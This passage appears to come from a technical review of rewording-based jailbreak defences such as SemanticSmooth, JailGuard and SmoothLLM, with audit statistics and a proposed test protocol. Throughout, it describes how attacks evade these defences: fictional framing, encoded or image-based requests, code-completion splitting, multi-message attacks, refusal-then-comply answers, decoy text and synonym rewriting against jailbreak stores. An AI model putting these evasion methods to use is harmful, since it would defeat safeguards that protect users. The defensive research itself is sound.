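Rewording that preserves a prompt's meaning can still stop an attack, because refusals also depend on wording. If translation restates a veiled request plainly, as Yung and colleagues suggest, the model may refuse it even though the request itself is unchanged.

Ji and colleagues suggest that summarizing a prompt works well against PAIR because it can remove the fictional setting that misled the model. One of their examples only partly supports this, because the summary left out a sentence saying that crime is legal in the story's world but kept the character, the plot and an instruction to begin the answer by agreeing.

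A summary that removes the whole fictional setting is unfaithful, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that a defence can benefit from choosing which parts of a prompt to remove. But a novelist's honest request also has a fictional setting, and if the defence removes it, the novelist may get a refusal or a factual answer instead of a scene.

The division between odd strings and meaningful text isn't clean either. Ji and colleagues sorted the readable tricks that emerged from 83 of their 100 paraphrased GCG prompts:

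- 25 asked for a particular output format, such as a poem.
- 23 presented the request as a programming task.
- 17 asked for a certain tone.
- 10 set up a role-play.
- 8 asked for the answer in another language.

In the other 17, the paraphrase dropped the suffix. Most of the tricks therefore survived as readable instructions. But few GCG attacks still worked after paraphrasing, so the exact string must have contributed something beyond its apparent meaning.

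Ordinary phrases can survive rewording. One of the backdoor triggers that survived back-translation in *AdvBDGen* was a fixed string, a short, everyday instruction placed beside the prompt. It is such common English that a translation system is unlikely to change it.

### An audit with fluent attacks

Pratap and colleagues tested the argument on six open models that they ran on their own workstation. They collected 100 attack prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts included role-plays, hypothetical scenarios and reworded requests.

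One of the defences was SemanticSmooth, by Ji and colleagues, which was run with seven reworded copies of each prompt and a majority vote. Before looking at the results, the researchers predicted that every copy would keep the harmful aim, that the attack success rate would stay the same or rise, and that the votes on each prompt would be nearly unanimous. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

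| Model | Attack success, no defence | With seven reworded copies and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean** | 13.33% | 16.00% |

Without a defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, so rewording had no working attack to disrupt and the attack success rate could only stay at zero or rise. Only the results from Phi-4 and Granite provide evidence about whether rewording disrupts attacks.

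The votes across each prompt's seven copies were nearly unanimous, as the researchers had predicted, though they report no counts. This suggests that the outcome depended on the prompt, not on how it was reworded. If each copy had an independent one-in-three chance of jailbreaking the model, all seven would agree only about 6% of the time.

The rise from 13.33% to 16.00% could be sampling noise. Attacks succeeded in 80 of 600 conversations without the defence and 192 of 1,200 with it. A standard test on these totals gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The increases on Phi-4 and Granite are not statistically significant on their own either (*p* is about 0.15 and 0.28). Averaging the changes within each model gives a borderline *p*-value of about 0.05, but that calculation treats every conversation as independent,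 which can't be right because each model had 200 conversations and there were only 100 prompts.

The audit therefore doesn't establish that rewording made the models less safe, but a large benefit is also unlikely. For Granite, even the favourable end of the 95% interval is only a fall from 56% to about 51%. On Vicuna, the same system with a random mixture of rewordings had cut the success of fluent attacks from 100% to 44%.

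Part of that difference may come from how the two teams chose their attacks. Ji and colleagues used only prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, so random variation could only lower the success rate. Pratap and colleagues counted all 100 prompts, including those that had failed, so chance could raise or lower the rate.

The method of judging can change the measured success rate by more than three points. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent harmful requests repeatedly in their original wording, without any attack. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers. An informal review by hand put it at 42%. Pratap and colleagues used one judge throughout, which avoids the worst of this problem.

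If the increase on Phi-4 and Granite is real, a likely cause is that some paraphrases state the request in a form that safety training did not cover. Pratap and colleagues point out that some attackers do this deliberately by rewriting harmful requests as persuasive ones.

Less faithful changes had mixed effects in the same audit. Another defence hid 30% of the tokens and had the model fill the gaps. Attack success on Granite fell from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, but on Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 36%. The researchers suggest that the model usually rebuilds a role-play from the remaining 70%, and that on Granite the gaps sometimes removed enough of the role-play to disrupt the attack.

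The audit also gives no separate results for synonym replacement and back-translation. The researchers did not measure how the rewording affected benign prompts, so the results don't show how much this ineffective defence would have reduced the model's usefulness to ordinary users. The attackers didn't know which defence was in place, and attackers who did know would do at least as well.

An attacker can also split a harmful request across several messages that each look harmless. A faithful rewording of each message also looks harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Pratap and colleagues tested such attacks only against a defence that monitors the whole conversation. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations overall, and in 75.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all single-message attacks.

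### Requests in code, symbols and images

Some attacks hide a harmful request by changing its form, such as by writing it in logical notation or Base64 (a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits) or showing it as text in an image. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording helped greatly against one such attack but hardly at all against the full set, even though these attacks depend on form.

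Researchers tested SemanticSmooth on two models that accept text and images, using 100 harmful requests and eleven attacks. SemanticSmooth made five summaries of each prompt and took a vote. The researchers counted the defence as failing on a request if any of the attacks worked, since a real attacker can choose among them. They also measured wrongful refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

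| Model | Requests broken, no defence | With SemanticSmooth | Wrongful refusals, no defence | With SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 81% | 26% | 24% |
| InternVL3-8B | 94% | 83% | 53% | 50% |

Repeating other parts of the experiment changed results by up to 8 points on Qwen and 10 on InternVL3, so these reductions are barely larger than the variation between runs. Making ten summaries instead of five didn't help on Qwen, where the share of broken requests went from 81% to 83%.

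The results for individual attacks on Qwen varied much more:

| Attack | No defence | With SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a code-completion task | 59% | 2% |
| Set theory | 47% | 40% |
| Formal logic | 26% | 42% |
| Base64 | 1% | 10% |
| Request scattered across a grid in an image | 34% | 51% |

The code attack supplies the harmful request in pieces, which the model puts together as it completes a program. Summarising the program stopped the attack because the summary no longer contained the working code the attack needed. Qwen answered a question about Python instead.

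A benign prompt containing code could lose information in the same way. The low rate of wrongful refusals doesn't rule this out, because the model may answer a question about the damaged program instead of refusing.

The system reworded only the text, so the images reached the model unchanged. Some attacks became more successful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an attack that works on most phrasings but happens to fail on the original can succeed in a vote over five summaries.

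These results are for summaries, not synonym replacement or back-translation. A synonym program would have even less to change in Base64 text, which contains no ordinary words to replace.

### Attacks that leave the answers alike

Pratap and colleagues' near-unanimous votes suggest that divergence detection will miss some attacks. Hua and colleagues give examples from their test of JailGuard.

In one example, the rewording preserved the prompt's meaning, so all three variants asked for the same forbidden kind of analysis, and the model complied each time. The answers were all about the same subject, so their divergence was low and JailGuard let the prompt through.

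An attack that rewording sometimes breaks can still have a good chance of escaping detection. If each of eight reworded variants independently has a 5% chance of breaking the attack, all eight leave it intact 66% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this falls to 43%.

Whether rewording disrupts an attack also depends on the model. Hua and colleagues note that one attack often succeeded on LLaVA under every change they made, which caused missed detections. If a model rarely refuses, its answers are less likely to diverge, so JailGuard may be least effective on such models even though they need it most.

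In another example, the attack told the model to begin with a moral objection and then comply. One variant led to a plain refusal. Another led to an answer that opened with much the same refusal and then gave the harmful material. Because the answers shared a long opening, they looked alike in the comparison even though only one was safe.

JailGuard's rule for eight refusals might have caught this attack, but the version Hua and colleagues describe doesn't include it. A system like SmoothLLM could do worse if it identified refusals only by the phrases they contain. It would count the harmful answer as a refusal and, if most answers were counted as refusals, might randomly choose the harmful one to send to the user. A judge that assessed the whole answer would avoid this mistake.

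### Attackers who know the defence

Chao and colleagues state that attacks made for an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. By the same reasoning, a detector's reported recall on attacks that weren't designed to evade it, such as JailGuard's 86.1%, is an upper bound on its recall against the best-informed attacker.

An attacker who can keep trying needs to get past the detector only once. If a detector catches 86% of working attack prompts and its mistakes are independent, there is a 78% chance that it misses at least one of ten different prompts. In practice, its mistakes aren't independent, because prompts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. This may slow down an attacker who tries only one type, but it helps an attacker who finds out which type the detector misses.

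With SemanticSmooth in place, the eleven encoded attacks succeeded on an average of 23.5% of requests on Qwen, but an attacker who could choose the best attack for each request succeeded on 81%. With ten summaries instead of five, the average fell to 22.0%, while the attacker's success rate rose to 83%. Reporting only the average would therefore show a small improvement and miss the rise in the attacker's success rate.

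Attackers can also include the defence in their search, which then favours phrasings that rewording is least likely to disrupt. PAIR kept most of its success against synonyms and translation on Vicuna this way. For text classifiers, *Lost In Translation* presents a method that can be added to existing attack programs to make altered texts survive back-translation.

Changing an attack to get past one check may weaken it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that first compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. To get past this comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o mini replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, stopping once a prompt was no longer similar enough to match a stored one. Of the 1,440 prompts, 232 escaped the comparison, 48 of those also got past a second check, and 20 of those jailbroke the target model.

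*GuardrailAgent* suggests that the synonyms may have removed cues that made the jailbreaks work. The final success rate of 1.4% is weak evidence for this, because the first two checks stopped most of the prompts before the target model could answer them. Of the 48 prompts that passed both checks, 20 (42%) succeeded. Measuring how much the synonyms weakened the prompts would require a comparison with the same prompts in their original wording, sent straight to the model.

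## How strong should the rewording be?

A detector that compares several variants can use fairly light rewording, because it needs only one variant to break an attack. If the model instead answers a single reworded prompt, that one variant has to break the attack, so the rewording has to be heavier. In both designs, stronger rewording spoils more benign prompts. Because attacks are rare in ordinary use, a small rise in the false positive rate can add far more false alarms than a large gain in recall adds detections.

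### What controls the strength

| Setting | Effect of raising it on attacks | Effect of raising it on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words replaced | Breaks more of them | Changes the meaning of more prompts |
| Number of pivot languages | Breaks more, with little gain beyond three in Yung and colleagues' test | Gives translation errors more chances to enter |
| Number of variants | Catches more | Raises more false alarms |
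| Divergence threshold | Catches fewer | Raises fewer false alarms |

The kind of pivot language matters too, since languages with little training data damage prompts more.

The right share of words to replace depends on the design, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an attack relies on a three-word phrase, and changing any of the three words makes the model refuse. A program replaces each word with a fixed probability, and 90% of its replacements preserve the meaning. The last column is for a benign prompt with 20 replaceable words.

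| Chance of replacing each word | One variant breaks the attack | A vote of ten copies stops it | At least one of eight variants breaks it | Benign variants with a changed meaning, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 11% | 92% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 91% | over 99.9% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.1 |

A detector with eight variants gains little from replacing more than 10% of the words, but a majority vote needs closer to 30%. These figures apply only to attacks that depend on exact wording.

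The length of a prompt also affects how much it changes. JailGuard's random insertion method has a 0.5% chance of adding its placeholder after each character. The request for a letter to a landlord about the broken heating has 61 characters, so about 74% of its variants would be identical to the original. A role-play of 2,000 characters would get about ten placeholders. This may be partly why insertion causes few false alarms, since jailbreak templates tend to be long and many benign requests are short. Replacing a fixed share of the words changes short prompts as heavily as long ones.

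### Setting the threshold

Zhang and colleagues tried divergence thresholds from 0.001 to 1 on 70% of their dataset and chose 0.02. As the threshold rose, precision rose and recall fell. Accuracy climbed steeply at first and then declined slowly. It usually peaked at a threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, and for most kinds of text edit it stayed near 80% from 0.01 to 0.1.

A detector's accuracy can stay the same while the kinds of mistakes it makes change a lot. In a dataset with 4,000 attacks and 6,000 benign prompts, a higher threshold might lower the false positive rate by two percentage points and recall by three. That means 120 fewer false alarms and 120 more missed attacks, so accuracy doesn't change. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the higher threshold avoids about 20 false alarms per 1,000 prompts and misses an extra 0.03 attacks, or about 666 false alarms avoided for each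 extra attack missed. A threshold chosen for accuracy on this dataset is therefore probably too low for ordinary use, unless a missed attack does hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm.

Some detectors are much more sensitive to the threshold. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's attention (how much weight it gives each token) on a prompt with its attention on a harmless sentence of similar length and grammar. In a test on Llama 2 with 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut accuracy from 97% to 75%, which means 44 more mistakes.

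A threshold that works on test prompts can also fail on real ones. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of curated instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign prompts, depending on the model. Resetting its threshold on real prompts corrected this but made it miss more attacks. On Llama 2, the false positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, while average recall across twelve types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

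Small differences in the threshold greatly changed recall for some attacks. In the same test on Llama 2, recall for one attack that adds a suffix to the prompt rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Two other tests found similar problems:

- In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors set to flag 1% of one collection of real chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.
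- In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity detector raised no false alarms on the 192 replies used to set its threshold. On replies to new kinds of task, it wrongly flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from another.

None of these detectors rewords prompts, but JailGuard's threshold could have the same weakness. The benign prompts used to test JailGuard came from instruction collections, so its false positive rate of 13.8% may not hold for real users' prompts. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune JailGuard's settings for their own model.

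### Choosing the number of variants

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of variants from 2 to 32, using 1,000 random prompts from their text dataset. The default mixture's recall rose from 66.25% with 2 variants to 100% with 32. For most methods, accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 variants and then fell. For synonym replacement and back-translation, extra variants tended to lower accuracy, in some cases below SmoothLLM's best accuracy of 76.9%. Zhang and colleagues recommend eight variants, or four to six when computation is limited.

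Accuracy fell because each additional variant of a benign prompt is another chance of an unusual answer, as happened with the question about Antarctica.

A simplified model shows how quickly this can add up. Assume that each variant of a benign prompt has the same chance *a* of producing an odd answer, independently of the others, and that one odd answer causes a false alarm. For *N* variants,

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ

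With eight variants, an *a* of 4% gives about the false positive rate that synonym replacement had in the main test, and 1.8% gives about that of the default mixture:

| Variants | False alarms if *a* = 4% | False alarms if *a* = 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 7% |
| 8 | 28% | 14% |
| 16 | 48% | 25% |
| 32 | 73% | 44% |

The model probably overestimates the increase, because odd answers cluster on certain prompts. A request for group names may produce different answers every time, while a simple sum almost never does. In the extreme case, where 28% of benign prompts always cause a false alarm and the rest never do, adding variants would not change the false alarm rate.

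The recall figures show similar clustering. If every variant had the same independent chance of exposing an attack, a recall of 66.25% with two variants would imply a 42% chance per variant, and eight variants would catch 98.7% of attacks. In the main test, eight variants caught 86.1%, so some attacks are evidently much harder to break than others.

The threshold also becomes less sensitive to a single odd answer as the number of variants grows, because that answer makes up a smaller part of the comparison. If the other answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, an odd answer triggers a flag once its similarity to the rest falls to about 0.73 among eight answers, or about 0.58 among 32. A developer who changes the number of variants therefore needs to reset the threshold.

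### When attacks are rare

The balance between recall and false alarms looks much worse when few prompts are attacks. The next table applies the rates from JailGuard's main test to 1,000 prompts, one of which is an attack:

| Perturbation | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 0.79 | 275 | 347 |
| Back-translation | 0.83 | 207 | 248 |
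| Default mixture | 0.86 | 138 | 160 |
| Targeted insertion | 0.79 | 115 | 146 |
| Punctuation insertion | 0.66 | 81 | 124 |

Punctuation insertion has the lowest recall of the five and the fewest false alarms per attack caught.

When attacks are this rare, a detector that catches 80% of them can wrongly flag only 0.08% of benign prompts before false alarms outnumber the attacks it catches. The false positive rate of targeted insertion is more than 140 times higher. A gentler edit can't lower it enough, so blocking every flagged prompt would be a poor policy for such a service.

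### Aiming the edits at repeated text

Targeted insertion is the best-tested way to improve the balance. It uses word counts to find the repetitive passages typical of jailbreak templates:

1. The program counts how often each word appears in the prompt.
2. It gives each sentence a score by adding up the counts of its words.
3. It selects the three sentences with the highest scores.
4. It inserts placeholders in those sentences with a probability of 2.5% per character, and elsewhere with a probability of 0.5%.

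In the Machiavelli role-play, "AIM" appears 19 times and "Niccolo" 8 times. One sentence mentions Niccolo once and AIM twice, so those names alone add 46 points to its score. The program doesn't divide a sentence's score by its length, so a long sentence can also score highly just because it contains many common words.

Targeting raised the recall of insertion from 70.2% to 79.2%, while the false positive rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.6%. On the full dataset, this amounts to 359 more attacks caught and 17 more false alarms. Targeting also raised the recall of replacement by six percentage points, but the false positive rate rose by about two.

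An attacker who knows the method could add harmless sentences full of repeated words to draw the edits away from the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 200 attack prompts:

| Perturbation | Caught, original attacks | Caught, with decoy text |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90% | 84% |
| Targeted insertion | 84% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82% | 80% |
| Random insertion | 80% | 78.5% |

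The decoy text hardly affected targeted insertion, lowering its recall by 1.5 points, the same drop as for random insertion. Even when the program chooses the wrong sentences, the rest of the prompt is still edited at the normal rate. However, the test used one fixed trick, and an attacker who could query the detector and keep revising might do better.

### Mixing different edits

Zhang and colleagues set the proportions of the three edits in JailGuard's default mixture, including the 24% share for back-translation, by reusing the answers they had collected for each edit. An optimiser repeatedly sampled those answers in different proportions and kept the mixture that worked best.

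The proportions of the edits mattered more than mixing them. Combining the same three edits in random proportions gave a recall of 85.0% and a false positive rate of about 18.3%, compared with 86.1% and 13.8% for the tuned mixture. The random mixture's accuracy was 83.0%, lower than the 84.7% for targeted insertion alone.

Even the tuned mixture isn't always the better choice. Compared with targeted insertion alone, it catches seven more attacks in every 100 but wrongly flags about two more benign prompts in every 100. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the mixture raises about 330 additional false alarms for each additional attack it catches. It makes more sense for a service where attacks make up a larger share of prompts.

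Ji and colleagues take mixing further with a learned policy that chooses the rewording for each prompt. There is also some evidence for applying synonym replacement after back-translation. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that this order improved a trained jailbreak detector, possibly because the synonyms restored some of the variety that translation had removed. But the researchers used the reworded prompts only as extra training data and did not compare the answers a model gave to them.

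### More faithful variants

Better synonyms might reduce false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them. A program could identify each word's sense before replacing it, or have a language model choose a replacement that fits the sentence. In the closest test, by Sagar and colleagues, choosing synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word slightly improved a text classifier's clean accuracy and its protection against a backdoor. Matching parts of speech is much cruder than matching senses, though, and would not prevent a swap between "brief" and "curt", since both are adjectives.

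A fidelity check could discard variants that change the meaning. Suppose that 8% of variants are unfaithful, as the judges found in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, and that the check removes 90% of these without rejecting any faithful ones. The share of eight-variant sets with at least one unfaithful variant would fall from 49% to about 7%. The check would prevent false alarms caused by changed meaning, but not those caused by open-ended requests.

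The check would need a model to compare meanings, because embedding similarity often misses a reversed instruction or a changed number. This would add a model call for each variant and expose the checking model to any instructions hidden in the prompt. The check could also discard variants that stopped an attack by garbling it.

Protecting names and numbers is simpler. A program could replace them with markers before rewording and restore them afterwards, and do the same for code and quotations. This would keep Kate Bush from becoming "Kate Shrub" and preserve the closing phrase that a user wanted in a poem. JailGuard's tests don't include this step either.

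Protecting parts of a prompt from rewording would also help some attackers. Mistranslating the name "AIM" probably helped JailGuard disrupt the Machiavelli role-play, and a program that protected names would not have mistranslated it. If the program never changed quotations, an attacker could also put an entire instruction in quotation marks. A safer rule might protect short items such as names, dates and amounts but allow changes to longer passages, although some users need those passages left intact.

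### Using a flag to start another check

A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to further checks instead of a refusal. Pu and colleagues tested a version of this with MirrorShield, which simplifies a flagged prompt and asks the model further questions, such as whether the prompt involves a sensitive topic, until the score returns to the safe range. The model then answers the refined prompt.

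MirrorShield reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks on Vicuna from 60.9% to 2.0%. It lowered Llama 2's win rate on AlpacaEval only from 69.6% to 68.6%, whereas paraphrasing every prompt cut it to 34.1%. MirrorShield needs access to the model's internal attention, so JailGuard might not do as well with the same procedure. The results do support rewording only suspicious prompts, as Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023.

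Another option is to combine JailGuard with a language model that judges the prompt directly, and to refuse only if both flag it. Suppose that the judge catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, which is more cautious than Azov and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If the two systems' mistakes were independent, the results for 1,000 prompts with one attack would be:

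| System | Attacks caught | False alarms | Answers to variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard alone | 0.86 | 138 | 8,000 |
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| JailGuard first, then the judge | 0.77 | 1.4 | 8,000 |
| Judge first, then JailGuard | 0.77 | 1.4 | about 90 |

The order doesn't affect the verdicts, but running the judge first avoids nearly all the rewording. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because both systems can wrongly flag the same harmless prompt if it looks dangerous. Requiring both systems to flag a prompt also lets through any attack that still works after rewording, even if the judge flags it. Whether rewording is worth adding depends on how much harm the judge's remaining false alarms would do.

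### Testing a new perturbation

Average results can hide large differences between attacks, so a test needs to report each type separately. In *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 23.7% to 30.3%. The increase came from one attack that spreads a request over several messages, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Across the other eight attacks, the average fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%.

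A reasonable test of a new perturbation would follow these steps:

1. Divide the prompts into separate sets for tuning the rewording, setting the threshold and measuring the final results.
2. Collect benign prompts from real users. Report separate results for ordinary requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and requests with exact requirements such as code or format rules.
3. Pair some attacks with benign prompts of the same structure, to check that the detector isn't just reacting to long or unusual layouts. *PatchBench* (2026) generates such pairs by keeping a request's structure and replacing its harmful aim, and its researchers checked about 50 generated sets by hand.
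4. Send unaltered copies of every prompt, attack or benign, as many times as there are variants. This shows how much the answers vary without rewording and how reliably each attack works.
5. Set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, using at least 1,000 of them. With only 200, the threshold would depend on about two prompts.
6. Measure the false positive rate again on the final test set, and report it alongside recall for each type of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend this because good overall scores can hide poor recall at a strict threshold. In their test, no detector that reads the model's internals had an average recall above 41.6% when set to flag 1% of benign prompts.
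7. Compare the new perturbation with targeted insertion and a direct judge at the same false positive rate, and report how many model calls each needs.
8. Repeat the test with an attacker who knows the method and can revise prompts against it.
9. Calculate the number of false alarms per attack caught, using a realistic estimate of how common attacks are.
10. Check the threshold again whenever the protected model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a quick check for detectors that read a model's internals, which uses the mean and spread of benign scores before and after an update to estimate how the false positive rate has changed.
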